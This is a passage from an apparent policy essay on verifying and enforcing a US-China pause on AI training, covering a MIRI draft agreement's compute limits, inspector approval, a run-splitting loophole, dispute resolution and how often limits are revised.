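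Under the MIRI draft, any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, whatever its purpose. The update is below the limit of 10²³ operations but above 10²², so the company has to report it in advance and hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing, and either can demand changes. They are in effect a small joint commission, and could approve the medical data, ask the company to leave out the coding exercises, and have the finished model tested.

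Advance approval is important because the training takes so little time. The draft also has a complaints procedure, under which the accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. In those five days, the large cluster could reach even the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations 17 times. If the inspectors deadlock, the training does not start, whereas in Korea a deadlock meant that suspicious shipments went unexamined.

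The exact text still has a gap. Its limits apply to each run separately, and developers need no approval for runs below 10²² operations. A company could therefore train the chatbot in twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations each, for a total of 1.08 × 10²³, which would be illegal as a single run. Negotiators could close the gap by applying the limits to the combined total of all later training of the same model.

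The draft is weaker once a dispute reaches its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Either the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the rules, and even a surprise inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies and could act alone, but the agreement would then no longer be settling the dispute.

A commission could settle smaller disputes more easily if it could impose a mild penalty. Charap and colleagues mention compensatory measures, which let the side that complied do something the agreement would otherwise forbid. If the American company exceeded its limit by 2 × 10²² operations, for instance, the commission could allow a Chinese company the same amount of extra training. Both countries would advance a little, but neither would gain on the other, and the pause could continue.

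### Exact limits, flexible standards and revision

Exact terms encourage people to work just outside them. The draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, so developers would have good reason to look for improvements that don't change them, such as writing better prompts or letting the model spend longer on each question. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on an important test. Similarly, the nuclear powers responded to the 1963 test ban by moving their tests underground.

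A flexible standard, such as a ban on anything that makes AI substantially more capable, would cover the prompts too, but it would produce more disputes. If it led to a serious dispute in 10 percent of months, and a quarter of these disputes ended the pause, the pause would have a 74 percent chance of lasting a year. If an exact limit reduced the disputes to 2 percent of months, the chance would rise to 94 percent. But if methods improved threefold during that year and the limit stayed the same, developers could lawfully build models that would have needed three times the permitted computation at the start. The exact limit would then restrain development less than the flexible standard.

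A good commission makes the choice between specific and flexible terms matter less. If it can settle four out of five of the disputes that would otherwise end the pause, a pause under the flexible standard also has a 94 percent chance of lasting a year. These figures are invented, but they give negotiators who want broad terms a reason to put more effort into the commission that interprets them.

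The other solution is to keep the limits exact and change them often. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body immediately change a training limit, the permitted size of a cluster or the boundary of banned research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either power can veto it, and a country that had just learned to do more with 10²⁴ operations would have a motive to do so.

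The draft has no schedule of automatic reductions, but negotiators could write one into the agreement from the start, so that a veto would block exceptions to the reductions rather than the reductions themselves. If the limit fell each year to a third of its previous level unless both governments agreed otherwise, a government that refused to cooperate would be left with the stricter limit. The two could agree to skip a reduction if the research ban worked and methods stopped improving.

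Larger changes would need an amendment, and the members would hold a review conference every three years. If progress is threefold each year, a fixed limit becomes 27 times looser between conferences, so they would be far too infrequent for adjusting the numbers and better suited to responding to political changes. *Does Flexibility Promote the Implementation of Civil War Ceasefire Agreements* notes that earlier researchers have cited shifts in power, new leaders and changes in public opinion as reasons why signatories break agreements. A new American president or a surge in Chinese chip production could also lead signatories to break a pause.

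Charap and colleagues would also have certain events, such as repeated violations, automatically trigger a renegotiation. They recognize that a government might break the rules on purpose to reopen the agreement when it has more leverage. They weigh this risk against what happened in Minsk, where the parties spent seven years defending terms that nobody was implementing. For an AI pause, a trigger based on measured progress, such as small models passing a test that only large ones used to pass, would be harder to abuse than one based on violations.

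### The unwritten understanding from Shenzhen

The governments are still a long way from texts like these. Bessent reported that the November talks produced an understanding to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but it is unwritten, and neither government has defined it.

"Involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target, that an officer approves a list of 500 targets in one minute, or only that somebody can switch the system off. If American intelligence found a Chinese weapon that people could only switch off, Washington could not show that Beijing had broken its word. The understanding is neither specific nor formal and has no joint commission to interpret it, so it has none of the features that went with longer peace in Fortna's study. It most resembles the Geneva statement of April 2014, which listed principles and left the details for later.

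Informal understandings can work for a time, as the nuclear test moratorium did. But most nuclear explosions were easy to recognise, whereas nobody outside a military headquarters can see how much a human contributed to a decision. The two countries could use the AI incident channel they agreed on in September to ask each other about a suspicious system, but they would first need a written definition of what is allowed.
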